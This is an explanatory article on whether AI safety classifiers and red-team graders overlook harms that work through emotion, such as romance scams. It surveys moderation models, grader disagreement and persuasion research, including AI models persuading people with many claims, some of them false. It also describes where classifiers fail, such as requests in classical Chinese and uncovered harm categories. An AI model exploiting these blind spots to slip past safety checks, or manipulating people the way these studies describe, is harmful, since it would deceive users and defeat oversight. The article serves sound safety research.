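# Do AI safety classifiers miss harms that work through emotion?

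## How classifiers and model graders decide that text is harmful

AI safety classifiers are programs that estimate whether text is dangerous. Chatbot companies use them to screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. Social networks use them to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to count how often a model produces harmful text in tests. There is far too much text for human reviewers to read, so a classifier's score often determines what people see.

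Some harmful text, such as a death threat or a recipe for a bomb, is easy to recognise. Other text harms people through their emotions. A swindler may be affectionate for weeks before mentioning money, and a rumour can make people afraid of their neighbours without using rude words. Emotional manipulation is influence that works by arousing or exploiting feeling in ways that bypass or weaken a person's deliberation. It is not yet known whether classifiers underrate it, and the premise is contested, partly because emotional appeals often persuade people less than factual ones do. Testing the idea requires some knowledge of how the classifiers work.

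### One message through a harm classifier

A harm classifier is a model that scores or labels text for one or more kinds of harm. An operator uses the results to block, flag or count the text. For example, an app might send every message it carries to OpenAI's free moderation service, including this invented one from someone the recipient met online a month ago: "I haven't told anyone else about this fund. If you trusted me, you would move your savings tonight."

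OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer documentation for that service, describes how the model then checks the text against a harm category list, the written set of harms that a classifier is told or trained to recognise. This list has thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. For each category, the model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the text belongs there. It also returns one overall flag. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The score at which a flag turns on is called the threshold.

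The app can then delete the message, warn the recipient, queue it for a human reviewer or let it pass. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Developers can also set their own thresholds, but they may need to reset them whenever OpenAI upgrades the model.

The message about the savings fits none of the thirteen descriptions well. It threatens nobody and gives no instructions for a crime, although it may well be part of one. The score measures only how well a text matches the listed descriptions, and finding out how often such a message gets through would require an audit on real scams.

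### Where a classifier gets its idea of harm

Traditionally, people build a classifier by labelling thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then training a model to predict the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If nearly all the unsafe examples contained an insult, the classifier could learn to flag insults rather than harm, and nothing in the training would correct it.

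OpenAI combined de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic text for its moderation model, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). How well the model's scores separate harmful from harmless text varies a lot by category. On a measure that covers all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, the model reaches 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment.

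In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier, with 395 million parameters, and compared it with a model three times the size that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The small classifier had an average F1 score of 82.9, and the reasoning model scored 82.1 while using about a hundred times as much compute. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that get flagged. Na suggests that reasoning may be unnecessary for this task, or that the standard test sets are too easy to show its benefit. If they are too easy, a good score on them is weak evidence that a classifier can detect subtle manipulation.

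A policy-reading classifier instead applies a rule that the operator supplies at the moment of use. *AdaGuard* (2026) defines it as a model that receives an input and a list of policies and returns "compliance" or "violation" for each policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of content and writes out its reasoning before its conclusion. The French company Mistral released a smaller classifier of this type, Shieldstral, in August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the operator phrases the policy as a plain yes-or-no question. For the savings message, an app's operator could ask, "Does this message use affection to press someone for money?"

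The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), gives the arithmetic. The model computes one number for the answer "yes" and one for "no", and the score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If the number for "yes" is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73. The default threshold is 0.5, so the model flags a text whenever the number for "yes" is higher.

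Models that classify text by reading a policy are flexible, but they can be inaccurate and slow. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model got credit for a text only if it matched the correct labels under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this 46.3% of the time, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based it. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that works from the policy alone. Because reading a policy is slow, in areas such as biology and self-harm OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses Safety Reasoner to review only the texts they flag. Safety Reasoner therefore never reviews a text that the small classifiers miss, even if its policy covers that text.

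A classifier may also fail to use a policy it is given. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of the social network Bluesky. As the rules became more detailed, general models improved and flagged roughly half as many posts. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta with its own built-in categories, did much worse than the general model it is built on (F1 of 0.14 against 0.44), and it still did worse with the full policy.

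Many recent classifiers are "model-built", meaning that a language model wrote the training examples, the labels or both. For Shieldstral, a language model rewrote safe texts into unsafe ones to produce about 4.4 million training samples. The developers also had a language model check the labels in public datasets, and removed every sample whose label didn't match the model's. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers began with a constitution of 46 policies and had models generate examples for 2,940 subcategories. The developers paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the classifier would learn to recognize intent rather than keywords.

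Model-built data is cheap and can cover rare cases, but it can also pass on a model's blind spot. Suppose people have marked a tender but coercive letter as harmful, and the checking model classifies it as harmless. Shieldstral's filter would then remove the letter from the training data as a labelling error. The filter also removes real errors, and public datasets contain many of them, so its net effect on emotional content needs to be measured.

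### One test output through a red-team grader

A model judge is a general language model prompted to rate or label text in place of a human rater. In red teaming, testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, and a model judge that decides whether the output counts as harmful is called a red-team grader.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of the procedure at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Testers ask a model with safeguards about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model writes a rubric listing the points a dangerous answer would contain. Further calls to a language model check which of these points the answer contains. The answer is judged harmful if it contains at least half as many of them as an answer from a model without safeguards.

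Judging text by the information it contains makes sense for weapons, where the danger lies in that information. It works badly for a manipulative letter, which can be short, vague and free of facts and still manipulate its reader. A rubric for such letters would have to describe their effect on the reader, which a grader can only guess from the text.

Other graders check text against a policy or a general set of behaviours. OpenAI uses language models to check whether test outputs are "not_unsafe" under the relevant policy. Anthropic has used its tool Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version built with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, has more than 170 ready-made starting points for these simulated conversations.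 Longer inputs are also becoming normal for deployed classifiers. For example, Mistral (2026) offers Mistral Moderation 2 for long, multi-turn conversations.

Whether a grader counts text as harmful depends heavily on its instructions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the evaluating model. Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators from these papers on the same 1,040 responses. The share counted as harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and on which of two models had written the responses. The cutoff also mattered. Using the same ratings from one judge, on a scale of 1 to 5, the share was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3%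 when only 5s did.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on several thousand outputs from attacked models and found that the judges often did little better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only outputs that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, but those are the outputs counted in reported attack success rates.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

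The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a classifier fails to flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Calculating either rate requires reference labels for which items are harmful. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one annotator provided these labels, marking 48 of the 1,040 responses as harmful and 992 as harmless. The rates below are calculated from the experiment's counts.

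| Evaluator | Harmful items missed (of 48) | Miss rate | Harmless items flagged (of 992) | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 15% | 27 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 6% | 20 | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 44% | 6 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 35 | 73% | 45 | 4.5% |

OpenAI's model has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs. A classifier can evidently flag harmless text of one kind and miss harmful text of another at the same threshold.

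Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. Operators usually have strong reasons to raise it, because harmful text is rare. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts to be unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation made no false alarms on these posts but missed 88% of the unsafe ones. The best general model missed a third of the unsafe posts, and nearly half of its flags were wrong, even though its false alarm rate was only about 1.5%. Anthropic sets its thresholds by limiting false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues tuned theirs so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has an average miss rate of 9.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.3% on seven public test sets, which cover a much wider range of harms.

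The rarity of harm probably makes emotional content especially hard to classify. People write about love, grief and fear all the time, nearly always harmlessly, so a classifier that flagged strong feeling would produce more false alarms than its operator could handle.

The labels used to test a classifier deserve as much suspicion as the classifier itself. HaloGuard's developers reviewed its remaining misses and concluded that most were errors in the test sets. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) merges existing datasets into a benchmark with 106 categories, some of them about human emotions. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.64 on it and Llama Guard 0.61, while the paper's own model, trained on the benchmark's training data, scored 0.83. Part of that lead must come from learning the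 benchmark's labelling conventions. Agreement with labels is useful to measure, but it does not show which messages change what people believe or do.

### A hypothesis that can fail

The claim that classifiers overlook emotional harm can be written as a difference between two miss rates:

G = P(not flagged | harmful, emotional) − P(not flagged | harmful, argumentative)

The vertical bar means "given that the item is". G is the miss gap at equal effect, and it is meaningful only if "harmful" is defined independently of the classifier. If the classifier's own flags defined harm, both miss rates would be zero regardless of what it overlooked. Labels from another model might miss the same harms. The standard should be measured susceptibility, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they see the content, compared with a control group that did not see it.

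Suppose researchers collect 100 emotional messages and 100 argumentative ones, all urging people towards the same bad investment, and confirm in an experiment that the two sets persuade readers equally well. A classifier flags 30 of the emotional messages and 80 of the argumentative ones. Its miss rates are 70% and 20%, so G is 50 percentage points. With sets of this size the margin of error is about 12 points, so the gap is real, but a gap of five points could easily be chance. If G had been near zero, the hypothesis would have failed for this classifier and this kind of message. A negative G would mean that the classifier misses more of the argumentative messages.

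The example depends on the arguments and the emotional appeals having equal effect. A second classifier might ignore style and flag 80% of messages with a strong effect and 30% of messages with a weak one. Given 100 strong arguments and 100 weak emotional appeals, it would produce the same counts, 80 and 30, but the 50-point gap would reflect a sensible response to weaker messages. Unequal effect can also hide a difference in how a classifier treats the two styles. A classifier that flags 60% of strong emotional messages and 60% of weak arguments looks fair, but it might flag 90% of strong arguments. Researchers therefore have to match the messages on measured effect, or compare them within narrow bands of it.

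G should also be reported with the false alarm rate. A classifier that flags everything or nothing has a G of zero. An operator could shrink the gap by flagging every strongly emotional message, but this would also flag harmless ones, such as love letters and appeals for sick relatives.

A positive G could arise in four ways. The list of harm categories may not include manipulation, so the classifier has no score for it. The classifier may have learned to rely on insults and threats, and so pass frightening or hateful claims that are worded civilly. It may score each message separately and miss a harm that exists only across weeks of friendly conversation. Or a model judge may be given the whole conversation and a policy that covers manipulation, but still give too little weight to emotion because it checks for claims and arguments. A missing category can be found by reading the list, but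 finding the other faults takes experiments.

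## When emotion persuades people and when it does not

The miss gap, G, compares emotional and argumentative messages that have the same measured effect on people. If emotional messages rarely had much effect, few of them would belong in that comparison, and a classifier that missed most of them would do little harm. Psychologists have studied the effects of emotion for decades, mostly with health warnings and advertisements. More recently, researchers have run much larger experiments in which AI models try to persuade people, and in these, facts played a bigger role than feelings.

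In this research, "emotional" can mean that a message describes something frightening, that its author expresses sadness, or that its reader feels afraid. Each of these can happen without the others, and some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from confusing them.

### Two routes to agreement

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking carefully about what a message claims. Someone who cares about the outcome, and has the time and ability to think, takes the central route, which means examining the arguments and changing their mind if the arguments are good. Someone who is tired, rushed or indifferent takes the peripheral route, relying on cues that need little thought, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. According to the model, opinions reached by the central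 route last longer and guide behaviour more reliably.

Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 with a proposal for a compulsory exam at the students' own university. Some students heard that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The researchers varied the quality of the arguments and attributed them either to an expert commission or to a high school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

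In this model, emotion can affect persuasion in several ways. If people are hardly thinking, a good mood can serve as a cue that the proposal is good. If they are thinking hard, the same mood can bias their thoughts. Strong fear can leave them less able to think at all. The invented message about the secret fund reads, "If you trusted me, you would move your savings tonight." A reader on the central route would ask what the fund is and who runs it, but the deadline leaves little time for such questions, and the appeal to trust makes asking them feel like an insult. A reader on the peripheral route may move the savings out of affection for the sender.

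Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, from the same period, describes a similar pair of processes. Systematic processing examines the content of a message, while heuristic processing applies rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right" or "a long list of arguments means a strong case". In this model, people think until they feel as confident as they want to be. Both processes can run at once, so trust in a speaker affects how someone interprets an ambiguous argument. An AI model that cites dozens of facts may be persuasive partly because people apply the rule about long lists.

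The main criticism of two-route models came from Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson in 1999. They pointed out that in most experiments the cues were short and came first, while the arguments were long and came later. The arguments therefore took more work, which may be why only careful readers used them. When Kruglanski and Thompson described the speaker's expertise at length, more motivated readers gave it more weight. They concluded that persuasion is a single process in which people draw conclusions from whatever evidence they are willing and able to use. Supporters of the older models answer that the routes were always meant to differ in the amount of thinking, whatever the thinking is about. Critics also complain that emotion can play so many parts in the elaboration likelihood model that almost any result fits it.

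On either view, an emotional message does not necessarily bypass thought. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a burning house, where fear is justified. To show that a message manipulates people emotionally, researchers need evidence that it made them think less or worse, not just that it contains emotional words.

### Strong feeling and narrow attention

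In 1996 the economist George Loewenstein gave a different account. He argued that "visceral factors", such as hunger, pain, craving and fear, can make people act against interests they are well aware of. As the feeling grows stronger, people put more value on whatever would satisfy or relieve it, and less on everything else. They also focus on the present. When calm, people underestimate how much the feeling will change their behaviour, so they take few precautions. On this account, scam victims need not believe a false argument. They may suspect that something is wrong and pay anyway, because refusing feels unbearable at that moment.

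*Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) describes how later researchers applied this idea to fraud. Langenderfer and Shimp proposed that arousal draws attention towards the promised reward and away from signs of deception. Wang and colleagues found that people who attended to the visceral cues in a phishing email put less effort into processing it, paid less attention to signs of deception and were more likely to respond.

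Fraudsters appeal to people's feelings. One analysis of more than 100 "Nigerian letter" scams found appeals to greed, guilt, lust and charity. Some agents selling bogus annuities were trained to put customers into an "emotional ether". *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a review, lists urgency, liking and reciprocation among the common features of scam messages, but it also lists high returns and claims to be official. A scam usually combines several of these features, so we cannot tell from its success which one persuaded the victim.

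Much of this work was theoretical, so Kircanski and colleagues ran an experiment with 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40. Each participant played a rigged computer game for money. One group lost a large sum early in each round and then gradually won money, with sounds such as clapping. Another group won early and then gradually lost, with sounds such as booing. A calm group played for tiny stakes without these sounds. After each of eight rounds, they saw a real advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had called misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed the claim and how likely they would be to buy the product.

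Excited and upset participants both reported a stronger intention to buy than calm ones, by about half a point, but their belief in the advertisements did not change significantly. This fits Loewenstein's account, since arousal seems to have made people want the products more without making the claims more credible. An experiment that measured only belief would have missed the effect on intention to buy. Arousal did not affect older people significantly more than younger ones.

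The result is still fragile. The main analysis covered only the 139 participants who reacted to the game as intended, and the effect was weaker when the researchers included everyone. They kept people who became aroused in the exciting and upsetting conditions and people who stayed calm in the calm condition, so the groups may have differed in temperament as well as in what happened to them. The calm participants in the main analysis did report more willingness to take investment risks than the excited ones. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. The researchers also told participants to ignore the cost when answering the question about buying, and nobody spent any money.

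Every group saw the same advertisements, and the emotion came from the game. The experiment is therefore evidence about the reader's state of mind, which a classifier given only the text cannot observe. It does not show that emotional wording in an advertisement would have the same effect.

### What fear appeals achieve

Research on fear appeals comes closer to testing the message itself. A fear appeal warns people of a danger they will face unless they do what the message recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal with those of a comparison group.

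The average effect was d = 0.29. This measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average with fear appeal − average without) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that about 61% of the people who saw the fear appeal would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. The effect is small but consistent, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The appeals worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was feasible or effective, and when people had to take the action only once.

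In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analysed 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour, and found that fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.31. The effect was 0.35 for messages that stated that the recommended action works, and 0.18 for messages that did not. Reassuring people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference. Messages about cancer had an effect of 0.55, but those about the environment or society had an effect of only 0.06. Because 80% of the messages were about health, the overall average is weak evidence about political messages.

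*Threatening communication* reports a stricter analysis, limited to the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. In these, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, meaning that the message or setting also gave people an effective way to respond (d = 0.31). Six studies are very few, but the pattern broadly agrees with the larger reviews.

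Direct evidence about behaviour is also scarce elsewhere. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, concludes that fear appeals improved many outcomes, including attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety messages, cites psychologists who doubt that emotions directly cause behaviour. In their view, fear changes what people think about, which can lead to many different actions.

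This research is of limited use for separating the effect of feeling from the effect of argument. Only 71 of the 248 studies in *Appealing to Fear* measured whether anyone felt afraid, and the messages also contained information. One message told women that one in fourteen of them would get breast cancer, and a more frightening version added, "You also run that risk!" The comparison group typically saw a milder message or none, so the results show that adding a threat helps, but not that a threat persuades better than a factual argument of the same length.

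Still, a familiar kind of scam creates the conditions in which fear works best. A caller who says that the police are coming, and that a single payment will stop them, describes a severe personal danger and promises an effective remedy that the victim has to use only once. Findings about true health warnings plausibly extend to lies of this kind, though the meta-analyses did not test this.

### Emotional wording and faulty arguments

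If emotion weakens deliberation, people should find it harder to spot bad reasoning in an emotional text. Chen and colleagues tested this with 200 short arguments, each containing one of five fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of their claim. Language models rewrote the arguments into 800 emotional versions that were supposed to keep the same faulty logic. One original argued in a circle that being overweight shortens life because it is unhealthy, and the emotional version described a "heartbreakingly shortened lifespan". Three people read each argument, named the fallacy if they found one, chose the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

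The researchers scored the readers on each fallacy with F1, as developers do with classifiers. The formula uses precision (P), the share of labels that are correct, and recall (R), the share of actual cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 40 arguments are circular, and readers label 30 as circular, 24 of them correctly. Precision is 24/30, or 0.8, and recall is 24/40, or 0.6, which gives an F1 of about 0.69. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the different labels.

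Readers scored 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional ones, a relative fall of 14.5%. Loaded words from one of the models lowered the score to 0.38. Yet the emotional versions were on average only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Readers found the arguments weak overall, rating them 1.67 out of 5 on average.

The fall in F1 may overstate the damage to people's reasoning. Readers called about 87% of all the arguments fallacious, so they usually noticed a flaw, and many of their errors must have been in naming the fallacy. In an earlier check of the rewriting methods, about 11% of the emotional versions did not preserve the original reasoning. The researchers then dropped a method that often disrupted the reasoning, but if any altered arguments remained, some of the answers scored as wrong may have been correct.

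People reported no emotion in about half of the readings. Their F1 was 0.28 when they felt fear, 0.44 when they felt no emotion and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. They also found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment. These figures are correlations, so the arguments that frightened people may have been harder to analyse. Still, they suggest that "emotion" is too broad a category. So does Chen and Eger's earlier finding that emotion had no effect on convincingness in more than half of cases.

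### Facts and political opinions

The strongest evidence against the power of emotion comes from experiments in which people talk to an AI model about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned different instructions to models. They counted the factual claims that each instruction produced and compared the counts with people's attitudes after the conversations. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and telling the model to supply information worked best. An instruction changes more than the number of claims, so this correlation alone does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

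In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues studied voters' conversations with AI models about candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They similarly found that the models changed some voters' preferences and relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of it false, rather than on sophisticated psychological techniques.

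A newer set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI model, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, relative to a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved it.

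| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won because it could supply so much information so quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how understood they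 felt by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

This does not mean that people weighed the evidence carefully. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell whether their partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is Chaiken's rule of thumb about long lists. Long, rapid messages may also leave less time to think of objections. A large number of claims can therefore weaken deliberation too, and a classifier that looked for manipulation only in emotional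 language would miss this.

The experiments did not directly compare emotion with facts. The researchers told every AI persuader to provide information, so the results don't show how an AI instructed to use emotion would have done against the same people. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But this doesn't isolate the effect of emotion, because the persuaders chose their own approach, and listening to someone is different from arousing fear or guilt.

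Most of the effect also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Emotions on Our Screens*, political scientists Talbot Andrews, Lauren Olson and Yanna Krupnikov report six experiments on how people respond when speakers express their own feelings. Nearly 6,400 people saw simulated news reports, text messages and TikTok posts about climate change. They rated expressions of fear or sadness as less authentic and less appropriate than neutral statements, even when they agreed with the speaker. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* presents this as a finding about persuasion, but the ratings don't measure persuasion. People who saw the emotional posts were no less worried about climate change afterwards.

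Andrews told the university's news service that stirring up people's feelings works well for getting them to care, but that showing one's own emotions may not change anyone's mind. The participants also did not know the speakers in these experiments, and tears may seem more like a trick when they come from a stranger than from a trusted friend.

### From opinions to actions

People's opinions and actions can each change without the other. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions, on topics from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

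In the second of two experiments, the models used one of eight strategies with each person. In "emotional activation", they used vivid imagery and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. In other strategies, they gave facts about the issue, helped people plan when and how they would act, or led them from small commitments to larger ones. A combined strategy let the models choose among all of these.

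A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral one. The combined strategy had the largest gain (23.7 points), followed by planning (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but had the smallest effect on signatures (16.2). Emotional activation ranked between facts and growing commitments. With only about 1,000 people per strategy, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that an emotional approach can get people to act, but not that it is especially effective.

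The experiments also found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. One comparison covered only 15 conditions and the other only eight, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. However, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did.

This affects how researchers should measure G. If they match emotional and argumentative messages on how far each changes opinions, they could treat a message as weak when it gets sympathetic readers to act. The test has to measure the harm that the classifier is meant to prevent.

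Facts can also get people to give money. In the last experiment on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. AI instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves increased them by 21.3 pence. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion, but also for every other technique, perhaps because they felt generally persuaded. The experiment cannot separate the effect of emotion from that of information.

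### Attitudes, money, attachment and groups

The evidence on stated political attitudes is good, and most of it suggests that facts, or at least claims that look like facts, persuade people more than emotion does. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other persuasive instructions. Emotion can still affect attitudes somewhat, but a classifier that flagged emotional political messages less often than factual ones might be right to do so, because the emotional ones tend to persuade less.

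There are good reasons to think that emotion affects whether people send money, though nobody has shown this for serious fraud. In a small experiment, emotional arousal raised people's stated intention to buy falsely advertised products, and fear appeals work best when they offer an effective, one-off remedy. However, the AI that raised the most money for charity had instructions to use facts. These results all concern hypothetical purchases, health advice or sums of up to a few pounds. Researchers cannot ethically test whether a message makes people hand over their savings, so evidence on large losses will have to come from real cases or safe simulations.

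Attachment matters most in a romance-baiting scam, a fraud that builds affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment. The experiments described here did not measure attachment, and their conversations were between strangers and typically lasted between 7 and 14 minutes. They therefore cannot show how affectionate messages build attachment over weeks, or how much that attachment changes a later decision about money. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. The finding that facts persuade better than emotional appeals in a short political chat is weak evidence about persuasion after two months of daily messages.

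The evidence on joining a group is similarly indirect. Signing a petition and agreeing to receive an organisation's emails is a small step towards membership. Emotional activation increased signing, but so did every other strategy, including one that encouraged people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts on their values. This effect was concentrated among existing supporters, which suggests that a recruiter might gain more from stirring up sympathisers than from converting opponents. Andrews also says that emotional posts can help people find a community, but this is a general observation, not a result of the six experiments. Joining an extremist movement takes far more commitment than signing a petition and usually happens much more slowly, and researchers who study radicalisation examine grievance and belonging over that longer period.

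## Harm category lists that leave out manipulation

A classifier with a fixed list of harm categories has no score for a harm outside that list. It may still flag a text that does such harm, but only because the text resembles a harm on the list. More training on the same labels won't help, since none of them marks the missing harm.

Deployed systems have gaps of this kind. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, a monitoring system found threats getting past it, and the developers picked six to study. Three were requests in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. The other three were kinds of harm the classifier did not cover: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation about physical harm, and help with gambling. The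 developers chose these cases because they had got through, so we can't infer from the even split which kind of failure is more common.

### What the main tools list

Llama Guard 4, the latest version of Meta's classifier, has 14 default categories. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the non-violent crimes category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" such crimes, including fraud and scams. Neither this list nor the one for Llama Guard 3, the previous version, has a category for manipulation.

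None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation model covers fraud or manipulation. The "illicit" category doesn't fit because it covers advice on how to commit a crime, which a scammer does not give the victim.

Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The tool can also score insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and attacks on identity. A romance scammer tries to keep the other person in the discussion, so a skilled scammer's messages should score very low for toxicity.

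The chip maker NVIDIA has a longer list. Its *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* documents a classifier with 23 categories, including separate ones for "Manipulation" and "Fraud/Deception". NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 content safety* describes a newer classifier that uses the same list.

| Tool | Names fraud? | Names manipulation? | Still offered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes, under non-violent crimes | No | Yes |
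| OpenAI's moderation model | No | No | Yes, free of charge |
| Perspective | No | No | Until December 31, 2026 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral | If the operator's policy does | If the operator's policy does | Yes |

None of the fixed lists has a category specifically for emotional exploitation, though NVIDIA's "Manipulation" category could include it. A category's name also doesn't guarantee what a classifier will catch, because that depends on the examples used for the category.

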